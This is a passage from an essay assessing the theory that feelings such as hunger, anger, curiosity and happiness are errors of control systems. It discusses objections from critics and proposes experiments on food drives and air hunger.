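Breathlessness can also reduce pain. *Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli* reports that extra carbon dioxide raised the amount of heat people could stand before it hurt, even though their skin was no cooler. If pain is the error between harm and some acceptable level of harm, either the acceptable level rose or the brain gave the error less weight, and the theory doesn't specify which.

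### Anger, curiosity and a fine view

Byrnes objects that angry people don't generally act to reduce their anger. They tend to look for more reasons to be angry, much as sad people look for reasons to be sad. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, host Spencer Greenberg added that two angry people often make each other angrier until they fight. Slime Mold Time Mold suggested that anger might be the error of a governor for control over social situations, but admitted that anger was one of the worst fits for their theory. They also pointed out that anger eventually falls to zero. This is weak evidence that anger is a control error, because a bruise also fades without any behaviour to correct it.

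Two control systems can drive each other's errors up, so Greenberg's quarrel is less damaging than it looks. Suppose each person tries to regain control by shouting 20% louder than the other. If the first shout has a loudness of 10, the next three are 12, 14.4 and 17.3. Each shout would reduce the shouter's error if the other person backed down. Two thermostats with different set points in one room would behave similarly, one heating harder as the other cooled harder.

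Brooding alone is harder to explain. In an experiment with 600 students, the psychologist Brad Bushman (2002) found that angry people who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had annoyed them ended up angrier than people who sat quietly. This doesn't rule out a control system, because an attempt to reduce an error can increase it, as when a thirsty sailor drinks seawater and gets thirstier. But a sailor who discovers this has a reason to stop. If people keep brooding after they know that it makes them angrier, they probably aren't doing it to reduce their anger.

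Slime Mold Time Mold count curiosity as an exception. It drives behaviour, but acting on it often makes people more curious, and someone who ignores it is merely frustrated. Curiosity may not be an exception, though. In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that it comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know, which is effectively a control error. Learning the answer to a quiz question closes one gap, but reading a good book on the same subject may open many more. This account is hard to test because what people want to know keeps changing. Unless researchers can measure the desired knowledge separately from the curiosity, they can explain any amount of curiosity by assuming a gap of the right size.

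Pleasure in a view is an even harder case, since Byrnes objected that a shortage of views explains nothing. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest a way to test such a claim, though their example is a possible drive to look at animals. If the drive is real, we would expect people to want to spend a while at the zoo and then be ready to leave. People who can't go would watch the geese in the park instead, and people who can't see any animals would become almost frantic.

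The important part of the test for views would be depriving people of them. Suppose people who had spent weeks in a windowless building grew increasingly restless, and a view of mountains or sea relieved the restlessness but company, exercise and daylight did not. That would be much better evidence of a need for views than people leaving a viewpoint after ten minutes, because people tire of most things they look at for long enough.

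### Happiness as a shrinking error

Slime Mold Time Mold exempt happiness from the one-for-one claim. They argue that it can't be an error, because behaviour drives errors to zero and people don't try to drive their happiness to zero. Correcting an error produces happiness, and large or fast corrections produce more than small or slow ones. The happiness then fades, perhaps from 100 points today to 50 tomorrow and 25 the day after.

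This is close to Keramati and Gutkin's definition of reward as the fall in drive. The main difference is speed. Slime Mold Time Mold say that gulping a glass of iced water on a hot day is far more pleasant than sipping it over an hour. The rate at which happiness fades in their model can't explain that. If the whole glass is worth 100 points and happiness halves each day, someone who sips steadily for an hour still has almost 99 points at the end. They therefore need a separate rule that gives extra weight to fast corrections.

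The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier built speed into their theory in 1990. They proposed that people have one loop that reduces an error and another that monitors how fast the error is shrinking. The monitoring loop has its own target rate. People feel good when the error shrinks faster than the target rate and bad when it shrinks more slowly. If the target is 2 units a minute, the two theories predict different feelings:

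| Hunger falls by | Slime Mold Time Mold | Carver and Scheier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units a minute | Much happiness | Good (+1) |
| 1 unit a minute | Some happiness | Bad (−1) |
| 0 units a minute | No new happiness | Worse (−2) |

Carver and Scheier treat feeling good as an error, because it means progress is faster than it needs to be. They predict that people who are ahead will ease off and turn to something else, which brings the rate of progress back to its target. Slime Mold Time Mold may therefore be too quick to argue that nobody tries to get rid of happiness, since people could reduce it by easing off without wanting to be less happy.

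On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Slime Mold Time Mold moved towards this position. They suggested that happiness may depend on how the correction people get differs from the one they expected, which would explain why a good but familiar sandwich brings little joy. But if a better correction than expected produces happiness, a worse one should produce the opposite. Since they say happiness can't go below zero, they would have to explain why disappointment either isn't a feeling or is the error of another governor.

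Byrnes makes a different objection, that Slime Mold Time Mold confuse happiness with pleasure. To him, pleasure is a feeling and happiness is a mood. The distinction matters because they also suggest that an animal uses happiness to judge whether to stick with its present strategies or try new ones. A mood could guide that choice because it might summarise how things have gone recently, but one brief pleasure would be a poor guide.

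He also argues that people enjoy roller coasters because excitement can itself be pleasant. An experiment on rats supports him, at least in suggesting that excitement can be rewarding. In 1951 Fred Sheffield and his colleagues let male rats run to a female but separated the pair before the male could ejaculate. The males learned to run to her faster, although the encounters presumably left them more aroused, so a drive-reduction theorist would have to identify which drive had fallen.

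### Too many hidden variables

Greenberg compared the theory's flexibility to the circles within circles that ancient astronomers used to describe the planets. With enough circles they could fit almost any path, so they learned little from the fit about what the planets were doing. Slime Mold Time Mold replied on the podcast that a paradigm can't be disproven, only found more or less useful. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it doesn't cover the specific claim that a particular feeling is a particular control error, which can be false.

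Slime Mold Time Mold quote William Powers's test for such claims at the start of their discussion of methods. An animal that is controlling a quantity will oppose anything that disturbs it, so if a researcher disturbs the proposed quantity and the animal does nothing, the researcher has picked the wrong one. To apply the test to feelings, a researcher would name the quantity first, measure it without asking how the person feels, and then check that both the feeling and the behaviour change with it.

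Air hunger is well suited to this question because researchers can measure both the drive to breathe and the volume of each breath. The setup in *Self-control of level of mechanical ventilation to minimize CO2 induced air hunger* (1996) would allow a stricter test. Six healthy adults, with their carbon dioxide at 46 mmHg, controlled their own ventilator and tried to keep air hunger as low as possible. If air hunger is a shortfall in breathing, people using this setup should choose about the same amount of air when low oxygen replaces high carbon dioxide, as long as both drive breathing equally. If they chose very different amounts, the shortfall would not explain air hunger, or at least not fully.

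The idea that thirst is a predicted error is also testable, because it implies that thirst will return when the prediction fails. Testing for a shortage of beautiful views would require a measure of the shortage other than the pleasure of seeing one.

### Taking hunger apart

Most of the tests that Slime Mold Time Mold propose are meant to count the drives. They follow the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who treated a substance as an element until someone split it. In their example, Joey wants onion rings. If he eats all the pretzels he wants and still wants avocado, and on another day eats all the avocado he wants and still wants pretzels, he probably has separate drives for salt and fat. If any food removes his interest in all the others, he has one drive for calories.

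Variety could confound this test, because people eat more when a meal offers several flavours. In one experiment from the early 1980s, they ate more pasta when it came in three shapes instead of one, even though a new shape meets no nutritional need. Slime Mold Time Mold call the room that people find for dessert clear evidence of at least two hungers, but those people may just be tired of the main course. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need foods that differ in nutrients or in taste, but not both.

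They also suggest looking for substitutes. Someone who craves bananas, avocados, potatoes and spinach may be short of potassium, which all four contain. If a drink of potassium chloride removes all four cravings, that would be good evidence of a potassium drive, especially if a drink that tastes the same but contains no potassium doesn't remove them. A related method is to block whatever an animal is trying to do and see what it does instead. They would also consider how much effort an animal makes, since a rat that presses a lever 1,000 times for water presumably wants the water itself.

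In a 1968 experiment, Paul Rozin gave rats separate supplies of sugar solution, protein solution and oil. When he diluted the protein to half strength, they drank enough extra to keep their protein intake about the same, and they compensated somewhat less well at a quarter strength. They still compensated when he added bitter quinine, so they weren't just drinking for the taste. When he diluted the sugar, they drank only a little more, and some drank no more. The rats therefore seem to regulate protein separately from calories. Slime Mold Time Mold are rightly cautious about the sugar result, because rats may regulate sugar too slowly for a short experiment to detect.

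None of these methods counts feelings. Rozin's rats may have felt a special hunger for protein, or the same hunger as always may have led them to it. Slime Mold Time Mold's closest evidence about feeling is a set of comments from people who ate almost nothing but potatoes for several days. Some said that ordinary hunger disappeared and that they knew they should eat only because they felt weak or faint. One wrote that hunger "literally feels different on this diet". Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that the diet had reduced the hunger for calories, leaving other hungers that usually go unnoticed. But these people had chosen an odd diet and knew what they were eating, and they may have felt faint simply because they ate too little.

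A better experiment would combine Rozin's method with a human version of Hull's. Volunteers could eat disguised menus like those in Gosby and colleagues' protein study, some low in protein and others low in salt, and sort the days by how their hunger felt. The experimenters would separately record what the volunteers ate when they could choose freely. If people chose protein after the low-protein menus but couldn't tell those days from the low-salt ones, they would have a drive for protein without a distinct feeling to go with it.
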